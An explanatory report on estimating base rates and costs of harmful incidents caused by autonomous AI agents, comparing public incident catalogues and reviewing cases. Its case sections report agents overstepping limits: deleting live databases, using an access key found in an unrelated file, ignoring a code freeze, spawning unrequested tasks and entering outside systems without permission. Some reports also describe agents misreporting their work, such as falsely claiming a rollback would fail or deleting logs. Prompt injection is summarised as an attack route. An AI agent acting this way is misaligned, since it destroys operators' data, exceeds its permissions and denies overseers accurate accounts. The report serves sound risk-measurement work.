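# Base rates for costly incidents caused by autonomous software agents

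## What counts as an agent incident, a cost and a base rate

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a command line, a database or a payment account. A person gives the agent a task, such as clearing a backlog of refunds, and the agent decides which steps to take. Because agents can delete files, reconfigure servers and send money, their mistakes can be expensive. Companies that deploy agents, their insurers and their regulators all need to know how likely an agent is to cause a loss above a given size within a given period.

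Risk estimates usually start with a base rate, which is the number of incidents per unit of activity in a comparable group of past cases, such as house fires per thousand insured houses per year. Computing one for agents requires counting incidents and measuring both their cost and the activity in which they occurred. Researchers have defined all three in different ways.

### Which events count

There is little dispute about what an agent is. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, describe it as a program whose language model picks the tools to use and then acts on what they return. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) defines an agent more loosely as any AI system that perceives its surroundings, reasons with some autonomy and acts toward a user's goals. The narrower definition works better for estimating costs because an agent reaches anything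 of value through its tools. It excludes a chatbot that gives bad tax advice but includes the same model if it has permission to file the return.

Definitions of an incident differ more. Here, an agent incident is an event in which an agent's own action caused real harm to someone. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, include any event involving agent use that causes harm "directly or indirectly", so they count cases where a person took the last step. Wang and colleagues require an action through a tool, but they accept an action that only achieved an attacker's goal, so they count demonstrations on shipped products and vendors' own evaluations as well as harm to real users.

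An invented case shows how much the wording of the rules matters. A wholesaler asks a coding agent to remove unused databases from its cloud account. The agent deletes the live order database, the warehouses stand idle for two days, and repairs and missed business cost the wholesaler $1.4 million. The table shows the result under each of the three rules when one fact is changed at a time.

| Version of the deletion | Agent's own action, real harm | Rule of Wang and colleagues | Rule of Ezell and colleagues |
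|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs it unsupervised | In | In | In |
| An engineer clicks "approve" and the agent runs it | In | In | In |
| The agent recommends it and an engineer types the command | Out | Out | In |
| An attacker's planted text tells the agent to run it | In | In | In |
| A scheduled script with no AI model runs it | Out | Out | Out |
| A researcher makes a shipped product delete a test database | Out | In | Out |

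Human approval is the hardest of these to handle. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates events in which the agent acted from events in which a person acted on its output. It also grades autonomy in four steps: assistant, copilot that needs approval, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. The grade is based on how independently the agent acted in the event rather than on the product's marketing, which is sensible because a customer may have switched the approval step off. Approved actions stay in the count here, since an engineer who approves two hundred prompts a day is not reviewing them closely. They should still be labeled, because a company that reads every command before it runs needs a different rate from one that reads none.

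*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) distinguishes safety reporting, which covers harm that an AI system does to others, from security reporting, which covers cases where an attacker exploits a weakness and the system's operator is the victim. The deletion caused by planted text fits both descriptions. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) sorts such events first by the operator's intent. If the operator is benign, the harm can come from the agent or its configuration, or from outside content that redirects the agent. In the latter case, the paper treats the attacker as the proximate cause. This report still counts the deletion as an incident, labeled as an attack, because the agent ran the command and the wholesaler bore the cost. It excludes cases where an operator deploys an agent in order to steal, because the loss is intended and not an operational failure. Attacks are labeled because accidents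 should grow roughly with the number of tasks, while attacks also depend on how many attackers there are and what they stand to gain, so a rate that combines the two may not carry over from one setting to another.

An agent that deletes a database selects that action as it runs, whereas a script that does the same is following the instructions its author wrote, including any errors in them. Kumar and colleagues therefore record whether the relevant component was generative AI, some other autonomous system or no AI at all. Older automation, such as trading algorithms and robotic process automation (software that repeats scripted clicks and keystrokes), is used in the estimate only for comparison.

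The last choice is whether to count events that harmed nobody. Kumar and colleagues treat harm as realized only when a real party experienced it, and they class a proof of concept against a live product as a demonstration. The OECD, whose definitions Ezell and colleagues quote, calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard". A near miss is a narrower category. It is an event that could have caused serious harm but that someone stopped or reversed, or that happened to do little damage. If the wholesaler had restored the database from a backup within minutes, the deletion would have been a near miss. Near misses don't count as losses, but they are evidence of how often losses could occur. The people who keep public incident catalogues make these choices differently, so their totals can differ even when they agree on the facts.

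### What counts as a cost

Direct loss means money lost, repair costs, compensation and interrupted business. It excludes falls in share price and damage to reputation. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, part of the international capital rules for banks, similarly excludes reputational risk. It includes legal fees, settlements and the cost of restoring what existed before the event, but not improvements the bank buys afterwards. That standard would count the wholesaler's overtime bill for rebuilding the database as a loss, but not the cost of the better backup system it installs a month later.

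A base rate also depends on whether losses are counted before or after recoveries. The Basel rules have banks use net loss, which is gross loss minus any recoveries already received, including insurance payments. That suits a rule about one bank's capital. For a base rate of losses to anybody, an insurance payment only moves the loss from the policyholder to the insurer without reducing it. The loss does shrink when the recipient of a mistaken transfer sends the money back.

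In this report, losses with a common cause count as one incident, however many victims share them. If a faulty update to an agent costs 500 customers $10,000 each, that is one incident of $5 million rather than 500 incidents too small to notice. Kumar and colleagues likewise give a campaign one record regardless of how many victims it had.

A costly incident is an agent incident whose direct loss exceeds a stated threshold. This report uses three thresholds: $1 million, $100 million and $1 billion. They are cumulative, so a $2 billion loss counts at all three levels, while the wholesaler's $1.4 million loss counts only at the lowest. *California SB 53* (2025), which covers large AI developers, uses the same figure as the highest threshold, including in its definition of catastrophic risk more than $1 billion in property damage or loss from a single incident. That provision is limited to property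 and to listed kinds of model behaviour, so it matches the threshold in amount but not in scope. Even the lowest threshold is well above the €20,000 at which Basel has banks start collecting loss events.

### From a count to a rate

Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could occur. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Insurers have long used different units of exposure for different risks. In their textbook on setting insurance prices, Werner and Modlin give one house insured for one year as the unit for home insurance, and payroll in hundreds of dollars as the unit for workers' compensation in the United States. For agents, the candidates include tasks, agent-hours and company-years, a company-year being one company using agents for one year. If the wholesaler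 doubles the work it gives its agents, its exposure doubles when measured in tasks but doesn't change when measured in company-years.

A count of incidents is very hard to interpret without a measure of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues point out that raw counts depend on how readily people observe and report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use ends in harm. If recorded incidents and use both triple while reporting habits stay the same, the agents have not become more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count, and over what period. For agents, the question might be: among companies that let agents change their production systems, how many suffer an agent incident with a direct loss above $1 million per calendar year? Replacing "let agents change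 their production systems" with "use AI" would add a great many companies to the denominator but few incidents to the numerator, giving a low rate that does not describe the risk to any particular group of companies.

Usage figures are often missing or private, so analysts usually have to estimate exposure from partial sources. Mengesha and colleagues advise giving no estimate when the plausible range for a quantity spans more than two orders of magnitude.

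A base rate comes from a group of past cases, called a reference class, and an analyst who lacks a long record for agents can use a class that includes other systems. For the wholesaler's agent, a close reference class would be coding agents with permission to delete production data, and a distant one would be every automated system that companies run. The close class resembles the case at hand but may have only a few years of records, while the distant class has plenty of records, many of them about systems unlike an agent. There is no formula for choosing between them, and comparing the answers from several classes is often more informative than defending one.

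Two further terms split the rate from the cost. Frequency is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, and severity is the cost of each. In Werner and Modlin's worked example, 100,000 claims on 2,000,000 exposures give a frequency of 5%, and losses of $300 million on those claims give an average severity of $3,000. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of $150 per exposure. A text from the Casualty Actuarial Society states the general identity: exposure times frequency times severity equals expected losses. A question about the chance of an incident needs only the first part of it:

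expected incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure

The expected number of costly incidents also depends on the share of incidents whose loss exceeds the threshold. As a purely illustrative example, if 10,000 companies used agents for a year and had two agent incidents per hundred company-years, there would be 200 incidents. If one incident in a hundred cost more than $1 million and one in ten thousand cost more than $1 billion, the expected number would be 2 above the first threshold and 0.02 above the second. The average loss is not enough to determine these shares, because operational losses tend to be heavy-tailed, with a few very large events making up much of the total.

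### From a rate to a probability

An expected number is not yet a probability. A year with two expected incidents may bring none, or five. The standard bridge is the Poisson model, which assumes that incidents arrive independently of one another at some average rate. Divide the year into *n* very short intervals and let λ (lambda) be the expected number of incidents in the whole year. Each interval then has a chance of about λ/*n* of containing an incident, and the chance that all of them stay empty is (1 − λ/*n*) multiplied by itself *n* times. As the intervals shrink, that product approaches exp(−λ), where exp is the exponential function. The chance of at least one incident is whatever remains:

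P(at least one) = 1 − exp(−λ)

If the expected number of incidents, λ, is 2, the chance of at least one is 86%. If λ is 0.02, the chance is 2%, almost equal to λ itself, so small rates can be treated as probabilities with little error. Large rates can't, because the expected number can rise without limit while the chance can't exceed 100%.

The formula also shows why a company, an insurer and a regulator with the same evidence can differ greatly in how much they worry. The illustrative figures above imply two incidents over $1 million per 10,000 company-years, so a single company has a 0.02% chance of one in a year. For an insurer that covers 1,000 such companies, λ = 0.2 and the chance of at least one incident of that size in a year is 18%. A regulator overseeing all 10,000 companies should expect to see one in most years.

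The formula still holds if the use of agents grows during the year, provided that λ is the expected total for the whole period, but it doesn't hold if incidents are dependent. Many companies run agents on the same few models, and one faulty update can bring an insurer claims from ten policyholders at once. If claims always came in groups of ten, the insurer's 0.2 expected claims would be 0.02 expected groups. The chance of any claim in a year would fall from 18% to 2%, but each group would leave the insurer with ten claims to pay. A calculation that assumed independence would get the average right but badly understate the number of claims in the worst years.

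### When the count is zero

An analyst's data may contain no incidents that caused the largest losses. Dividing zero by the exposure gives a rate of zero, which is almost certainly too low. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applies a simple formula, often called the rule of three, to the same problem in surgery, where a series of operations may have no complications. After zero events in *n* cases, with *n* above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the probability of the event is about 3/*n*.

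The 3 comes from finding the highest true probability *p* that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record. The chance of no event in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*, and setting this equal to 5% gives *np* ≈ 3. The Poisson formula gives the same result, since the chance of seeing no incidents when three are expected is exp(−3), or about 5%.

Suppose the wholesaler had first run its agent on 10,000 tasks without a harmful deletion. The rule puts the upper limit at 3 in 10,000 tasks. At a million tasks a year, the trial would still be consistent with as many as 300 harmful deletions a year. Lowering the limit to one in a million would have required three million tasks without a harmful deletion. Those tasks would also have needed to be of the same kind as the later ones, since a trial in a sandbox is weak evidence about live systems.

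The result is an upper limit, though people sometimes misread it as an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance on drug safety favors the rule over rates from voluntary reports when a side effect is discovered only after a drug goes on sale. The same article warns that the rule can make such an effect look more common than it is. A more serious weakness is that a count of zero may leave out incidents nobody detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any claim that no harm occurred how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. For an agent, *n* should include only the tasks whose results somebody checked. If the wholesaler's staff checked one task in ten, *n* is 1,000 and the upper limit is 3 in 1,000.

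## How many incidents the public catalogues record

Several groups keep public catalogues of AI incidents, built mostly from news stories, company statements and security advisories. In the second half of 2026, the main catalogues each held from 199 to more than 17,000 records. Most of that gap comes from the groups' different rules for turning events into records.

### Catalogues of all AI incidents

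The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, now runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection launched in 2020. Its editors work from published reports, which anyone can submit. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system. The database therefore includes near misses and unproven allegations as well as confirmed losses.

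The AI Incident Database counts each event once, however many articles cover it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives totals of more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident. Under the database's guide, editors should check that the record describes a specific event, that the harm would not have happened but for the AI, and that the harm goes beyond ordinary friction. They should also avoid mistaking a later article or lawsuit for a new event. If the wholesaler's deleted order database led to four news stories and a court case, it would still be one incident. Editors can also file a very similar event as a "variant" of an existing incident, because every new entry takes up their time. Twenty companies that lost data to the same fault in the same product might therefore add very little to the total.

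The total also depends on what a few people choose to read. The AI Incident Database lists two incident editors and credits one of them, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, followed by anonymous submitters with 156. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that the batch for May to July 2026 contains a cluster from Kosovo because he had worked backwards through local news coverage there. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

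According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. Those totals keep changing as editors add older events. The quarterly roundups count new entries by the date they were added to the database. There were 101 from August to October 2025, 108 from November to January, 109 from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July, for a total of 466 in twelve months. Many of these entries describe events from earlier years, so the difference between 466 and the 362 for 2025 is not evidence of growth.

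Only a small part of this concerns agents. For February to April, Atherton listed seven failures of agents or coding tools and, separately, five cases of AI-assisted hacking or misuse. For May to July, Atherton merged the two headings and listed eleven incidents. The combined count therefore fell from twelve to eleven, although several agent events from late July missed the cutoff. Some of the eleven are not agent incidents in the sense used here, such as Google's allegation that a group used its Gemini model to create phishing sites. Some incidents also enter the database late. A personal agent's attempt to delete a Meta employee's emails on February 23 was added only in the May to July batch.

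The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, runs a monitor that uses software to do what editors do at AIID. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. A commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event. The monitor takes in the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. One language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible future harm) and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Software then finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and a model determines whether the new event belongs with any of them.

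The OECD does not independently verify the news reports. It adds articles to an event for only four days and acknowledges that later coverage is likely to be recorded as a separate event. This matters especially for costly failures, because a company's own account of an outage, or a lawsuit over it, can appear weeks later.

In mid-September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards. One hazard was Meta's launch of Muse, an agent that books flights and makes purchases. It had harmed nobody, but experts and users had raised privacy concerns. Two other hazards, both dated September 12, appear to describe the same call by the heads of AI companies to slow down development. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's monthly count of incidents, excluding hazards, peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. The monitor therefore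 adds almost as many incidents in a month as AIID recorded in all of 2025. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

### Agent cases within the general catalogues

A third general collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy repository (AIAAIC), is edited by hand, like AIID, but also covers controversies and systems that use no AI. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* combined the two collections to study how agents fail the people who use or encounter them. It reports that AIAAIC held 2,249 records and AIID held 1,505 on June 17, 2026. The study first compared the records with "agent" in the title, 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in AIID, and found only six events that appeared in both.

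The researchers then searched for candidates using the names of 98 agent products, the catalogues' own "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing 29 duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each against its news sources and excluded 255: 135 did not involve an agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and 68 did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it. That left 695 incidents. They also checked 280 of the records their search had not picked up and found 23 more that qualified. At that rate, the two catalogues would contain roughly 230 further cases.

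The total of 695 is much larger than any count of agent incidents under the narrow definition because the study uses the broad one. It classified 453 incidents (65%) as low autonomy, where a person takes part at each step. Many of these are chatbot failures, such as ChatGPT inventing articles by *The Guardian*. The other 242 (35%) involved high autonomy, where the system made and carried out decisions while people delegated, approved or watched. Even this group includes a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, which is not the kind of agent this report covers.

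In the study, systems most often failed by going beyond what the user thought they had delegated. This happened in 261 incidents, 91 of them at high autonomy. The researchers warn that their counts cover only publicly recorded incidents and do not show how common each failure is in use.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues built their registry for agents. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and academic demonstrations, and found 602 candidates. After merging 115 duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 5, 2026. Each record needs a working link and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. The team set aside 52 leads that lacked such support. A second person reviewed every record but could see the first person's labels, so the review can catch mistakes but doesn't measure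 how often two people would agree independently. The quotations also prove only that a source made a claim, not that the claim is true. The team's employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

In 336 of the records, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of these (24%) involved realized harm. Kumar and colleagues reject using the 24% as the probability that an agent fails or that a failure does damage, and a breakdown of the 336 records shows why.

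| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the field | 56 | 44 |
| Failure without an attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Vulnerability that a researcher or vendor disclosed | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |

Nearly three-quarters of the records come from people who looked for weaknesses and published them, usually before anyone suffered harm. If they had published twice as many, with the same small share of harmful cases, the share of all records with realized harm would have dropped from 24% to about 15% without any agent becoming safer. A single security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them with realized harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. The registry also omits tasks that agents completed without trouble, which are needed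 to calculate a failure rate.

The same problem affects the registry's figures on autonomy. Harm was real in 8% of the records for assistants, 8% for copilots that need approval, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. This increase is not strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because the records for less autonomous systems consist almost entirely of disclosures and demonstrations. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue to give each group the same mix of record types, the shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, in the same order. The adjusted figures are also weak, since copilots that need approval have very few records of harm in the field.

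The registry's 487 records include 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which did real harm. The 87 is the registry's most relevant figure for operational failures, but it covers more than agents. Only 34 of these failures involve a generative system that acted on its own. Another 43 come from machines that contain no generative AI, such as self-driving vehicles. In the other ten, the system did not take the harmful action itself.

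### The ROGUE-AI catalogue

Wang and colleagues compiled their catalogue, ROGUE-AI, to rebuild reported incidents and test what caused them. They used AI agents to run six rounds of web searches for events first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Another agent then compared each report with the most detailed source it could open, such as the company's own account or a security advisory. Of 253 incidents, 168 were confirmed as recorded and 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. One of those two was the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show. A headline blamed an AI agent, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

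Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 were eligible for rebuilding. Wang and colleagues left out cases in which the agent did not choose the harmful action, its owner was malicious or the vendor's own infrastructure failed, along with cases that they could not reproduce without training a model. The 199 fall into four groups by evidence:

- 72 caused harm in the wild;
- 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on products already on sale;
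- 28 came from vendors' own evaluations of their models;
- 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports.

The first two groups have very different causes. An attacker was present in 88 of the 89 demonstrations, and 76 used prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or email redirects the agent. Of the 72 incidents with harm in the wild, 62 had no attacker and only two involved prompt injection. Language models assigned the labels, so the count of 62 is approximate. Another model labeled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, and its labels for whether an attacker was present matched in 66 of them.

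The most common cause among the 72 incidents was a wrong target (23 incidents), meaning the agent acted on the wrong database, folder, recipient or amount. The wholesaler's deletion would belong in this group. In 21 incidents, the agent did roughly what it was asked but took a drastic step that a person would normally have had to confirm. In ten it strayed outside the scope of its task, and in seven it broke an explicit instruction. The most common harm was data loss (32 incidents), followed by disclosure of data and escape from a restricted environment (ten each). Coding agents account for 67 of the 199 eligible incidents, more than agents in any other setting.

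The catalogue has 13 incidents without an attacker from 2025 and 77 from January to October 2026. Incidents with an attacker grew much less, from 50 to 59. The increase in incidents without an attacker overstates the growth in harm, because the 90 incidents include vendor evaluations. Wang and colleagues report that 62 of the 90 did harm in the wild, but do not divide these by year. Even if the other 28 all fell in 2026, that year would still have 49 harmful incidents without an attacker, compared with 13 in 2025. Reports of real harm without an attacker therefore grew by a factor of at least 3.7. Growth in the use of agents and in press interest could account for some or all of this.

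### Why the totals differ

| Catalogue | Period | Scope | Count | Share with real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | To June 17, 2026 | Alleged harm or near harm from any AI system | 1,505 | No figure |
| AIAAIC | To June 17, 2026 | Incidents and controversies, including non-AI automation | 2,249 | No figure |
| OECD monitor | To mid-September 2026 | News of harm or possible harm from any AI system | About 17,629 | No figure |
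| *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* | To June 17, 2026 | Failures of agents, broadly defined, toward people | 695 | All, as a condition of entry |
| Kumar and colleagues, full registry | 2022 to September 5, 2026 | Agent-related events, vulnerabilities and demonstrations | 487 | 38% (184) |
| Kumar and colleagues, generative system acted | 2022 to September 5, 2026 | As above, only where the system took the action | 336 | 24% (81) |
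| Wang and colleagues | January 2025 to October 2026 | Verified events in which an agent chose the harmful action | 199 | 36% (72) |

Scope explains the largest differences, since most entries in the general catalogues are deepfakes, scams, chatbot harms and other matters that involve no agent. The choice of sources also has a large effect. Wang and colleagues cite work by Hasan and Biswas, who searched 16,586 problem reports that users of coding tools had posted on GitHub and found 547 operational safety failures. That is more than the total number of incidents in the Agent Incident Registry, even though the failures all involved one type of product. By contrast, the evaluation group METR lists 44 agent incidents, which it scores for overreach and deception.

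The two agent catalogues also differ in how much of the harm is accidental. Failures without an attacker make up 34 of the 81 harmful events in the registry (42%) but 62 of the 72 in ROGUE-AI (86%). This is probably partly because Kumar and colleagues searched security advisories and threat intelligence, where attacks are common, while Wang and colleagues put attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group. But adding those ten campaigns to the 72 would lower the ROGUE-AI share only to 76%, so most of the gap would remain. The two counts are therefore a better starting point for estimating accidents than either percentage.

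The counts also cannot be added together, because the catalogues overlap. Both include the deletion of a company's live database by a coding agent from the software firm Replit in July 2025, and nobody has published a full comparison of the two. Under each team's own definitions, the combined number of harmful events is at least 81, the total if every ROGUE-AI case is also in the registry, and less than 153, the sum of the two counts.

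Neither catalogue shows how many of these events cost more than $1 million. Wang and colleagues classify harm by kind, not by amount. The registry has a field for the size of the financial loss, but so few sources include a figure that Kumar and colleagues left the field out of their analysis.

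## What recorded agent incidents have cost

The catalogues rarely record losses in money, so finding out what agent incidents cost requires going through individual cases. Most of the best-known cases have no published cost. The figures that do exist are often paper values, estimates, or bills that an agent may not have caused.

### Deleted databases

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* follows the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database. Together they give this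 sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the software that customers don't use, when it hit a problem with its login credentials.
2. It chose to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, although nobody had asked for a deletion.
3. To get permission, it used an access key that it found in an unrelated file. Railway offers keys limited to a single project, but this one opened everything in the account.
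4. It sent Railway's servers one deletion command. Railway's dashboard delays deletions by 48 hours so that customers can undo them, but the older route that the agent used deleted the volume immediately and asked for no confirmation. The volume held the live database.
5. The same command made the backups look as if they were gone too.

The deletion took nine seconds and caused about 30 hours of disruption. Some rental firms could not find records for customers who had come to pick up their cars, and PocketOS began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Railway's chief executive then restored the data within 30 minutes of getting in touch with Crane. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the route the agent used.

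Crane faulted Railway and the makers of coding agents, while Railway's chief executive described a "rogue customer AI" with a key that allowed everything. The incident belongs in the count regardless of who was at fault, because the agent chose and carried out the deletion. Railway's design greatly affected the cost, since the deletion would probably have been a near miss with the delay in place.

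Nobody has published a dollar figure. To lose more than $1 million in 30 hours, PocketOS and its customers would have had to lose more than $33,000 an hour, which seems unlikely for what Crane called a small business, even counting its customers' losses. Early reports can also make such a case look worse than it was. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists "significant data loss" and does not mention the recovery.

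In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out the agent and had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent also wrongly reported that a rollback would not work, and Lemkin recovered the data by hand. Fortune gives no cost for the incident, but Lemkin probably lost little more than his time.

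In early 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the live system behind DataTalks.Club, including years of course data. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which led Anthropic's Claude Code to delete the real system instead of duplicates. Grigorev had let the agent both plan and execute the changes. Support staff at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, helped restore the data. No cost has been published.

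All three meet this report's definition of an agent incident, and each probably cost well under $1 million. The recoveries kept the losses down. Without its recovery, PocketOS would have permanently lost three months of reservations.

### Mistaken payments and runaway bills

Even incidents that involve money directly can be hard to price, and the most famous one has three different cost figures. In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an experimental trading agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in the cryptocurrency Solana. Strangers then created a coin named after the agent and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. When a user on X asked for 4 Solana, worth about $300, to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent sent its entire holding of the new coin.

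SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* relays Pash's explanation that the agent's session crashed because a tool's name was too long. After a restart, the agent still had its notes on disk but had lost the conversation, including the fact that it already owned about 52 million coins. It bought a small number to give away, checked its balance, mistook all 52 million for the new purchase, and sent them.

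SolanaFloor and OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* both value the transfer at about $441,000. ForkLog values it at about $250,000, in line with the agent's own post about "a quarter million dollars". The two figures probably differ because the same coins were priced at different times. COIN360 reports that the price rose from $0.0038 to $0.011 as the story spread, so 52 million coins would have been worth between $198,000 and $572,000.

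The direct loss was about $40,000, so neither of the earlier figures measures it well. The recipient received only about that much after selling everything within about 15 minutes, probably because there were too few buyers. The agent would have struggled to get much more by selling at the same time, and most of the coins had been a gift. The wallet later grew to more than $300,000, helped by trading fees and the publicity, but that was new income, not a recovery of what the agent had sent.

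Another incident cost slightly more, with an agent at an unnamed financial company incurring about $50,000 in cloud charges in under an hour. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, relays the incident from a report by Google Cloud and its security subsidiary Mandiant. The company used the agent to resolve anomalies in its accounts. One record contained a corrupted value, and when the tool for formatting it failed, the agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid requests at about $3.30 each. The agent could also write to the company's billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions. The $50,000 covers only the cloud charges, so the full loss was higher by an unknown amount.

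*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) describes a similar failure in July 2026. OpenAI's coding agent Codex started 826 further tasks from a single prompt and used an estimated $78,000 of computing before anyone noticed. The prompt had asked it to check a user interface, but it went on to work on servers, login systems and a software release. The evidence is a single trade publication's report and the charge is an estimate, so this case deserves less weight than the accounting case.

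The largest reported bill, $1.8 million, comes from Amazon. The *Financial Times* described internal figures on a project that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to match author records with products in Amazon's store. According to The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*, the project ran 860% over budget, went unnoticed for five months and failed. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task* adds two smaller overruns from the same report, $541,000 on a financial auditing tool and $134,000 on a delivery system. Amazon called the cases small, isolated examples.

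The retellings differ on whether the $1.8 million was the total bill (The Next Web) or the amount above budget (Hüseynzadə, 2026, *Amazon incurs $2.48 million in additional costs due to AI errors*). At 860% over budget, the first reading implies a budget of about $188,000 and an overrun of about $1.6 million, and the second implies a budget of about $209,000 and a total of about $2 million. The overspend exceeds $1 million either way. The three projects had no known common cause, so they count separately, and only the largest passes the threshold.

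It is less clear that an agent caused the overspend. Hüseynzadə calls the system an AI agent, but The Next Web calls it a job and Tom's Hardware a deployment. An ordinary program can match records by sending each one to a model, in which case the program's author, not the model, decides how many requests to make. The Next Web suggests that such bills can come from a program that keeps repeating a request, or from one run on the whole catalogue instead of a sample, but it does not identify either as the cause here. The overspend therefore counts as a possible agent incident.

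The Next Web mentions a $1.3 million OpenAI bill for one developer but gives no details showing that an agent exceeded its instructions, so this section excludes the bill.

### Outages at Amazon

Some reports also link Amazon outages to AI, but no costs have been published. The clearest candidate is an AWS outage in December 2025, which Nolan, citing the *Financial Times*, says occurred after engineers let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes. Amazon called it user error. User error doesn't rule out an agent incident, because an agent given permissions it should never have had can still make the harmful change itself. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon responded to several such outages by restricting its agents, which until then had the same permissions as the senior engineers they worked for.

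The evidence that an agent caused the retail website's failures is weaker. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four high-severity incidents in a single week in March 2026 and links the site's failures to "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent took from an old wiki. If an engineer acted on that advice, the event does not count as an agent incident, because a person took the harmful step.

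Amazon has said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. Internal documents seen by CNBC and the *Financial Times* originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but Amazon removed the reference before the meeting that discussed the incidents. The documents are a good reason to doubt Amazon's denial, but they don't show that an agent made any of the changes itself, because "assisted" also covers code that an engineer reviewed and released.

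A large unpublished loss could most easily have come from these outages. Amazon's quarterly revenue of more than $181 billion averages about $1 million every 43 seconds. This rate doesn't measure the cost of an outage, because the revenue includes businesses that a website failure doesn't affect, and many shoppers come back later. But even a short outage could pass the lowest threshold.

### OpenAI's review of its own agents

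In the most expensive confirmed case, OpenAI's agents gained access to outside organizations' systems without permission during 2026, and OpenAI has been paying to find out what they did. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), a Reuters story, says that OpenAI was broadly reviewing its models' activity after they accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

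In Australia, one of the countries affected, OpenAI's agents entered a government portal for Medicare data in June but did not reach individuals' medical records. The government heard about it almost three months later (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). By early October, OpenAI had notified Australia about six government sites.

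OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide as of September 26, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). These notifications should not be counted as agent incidents, because OpenAI says a notification does not necessarily mean that anyone's system was compromised or data stolen (Kitson, *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, 2026). OpenAI also sends one when it is unclear whether the information was meant to be public.

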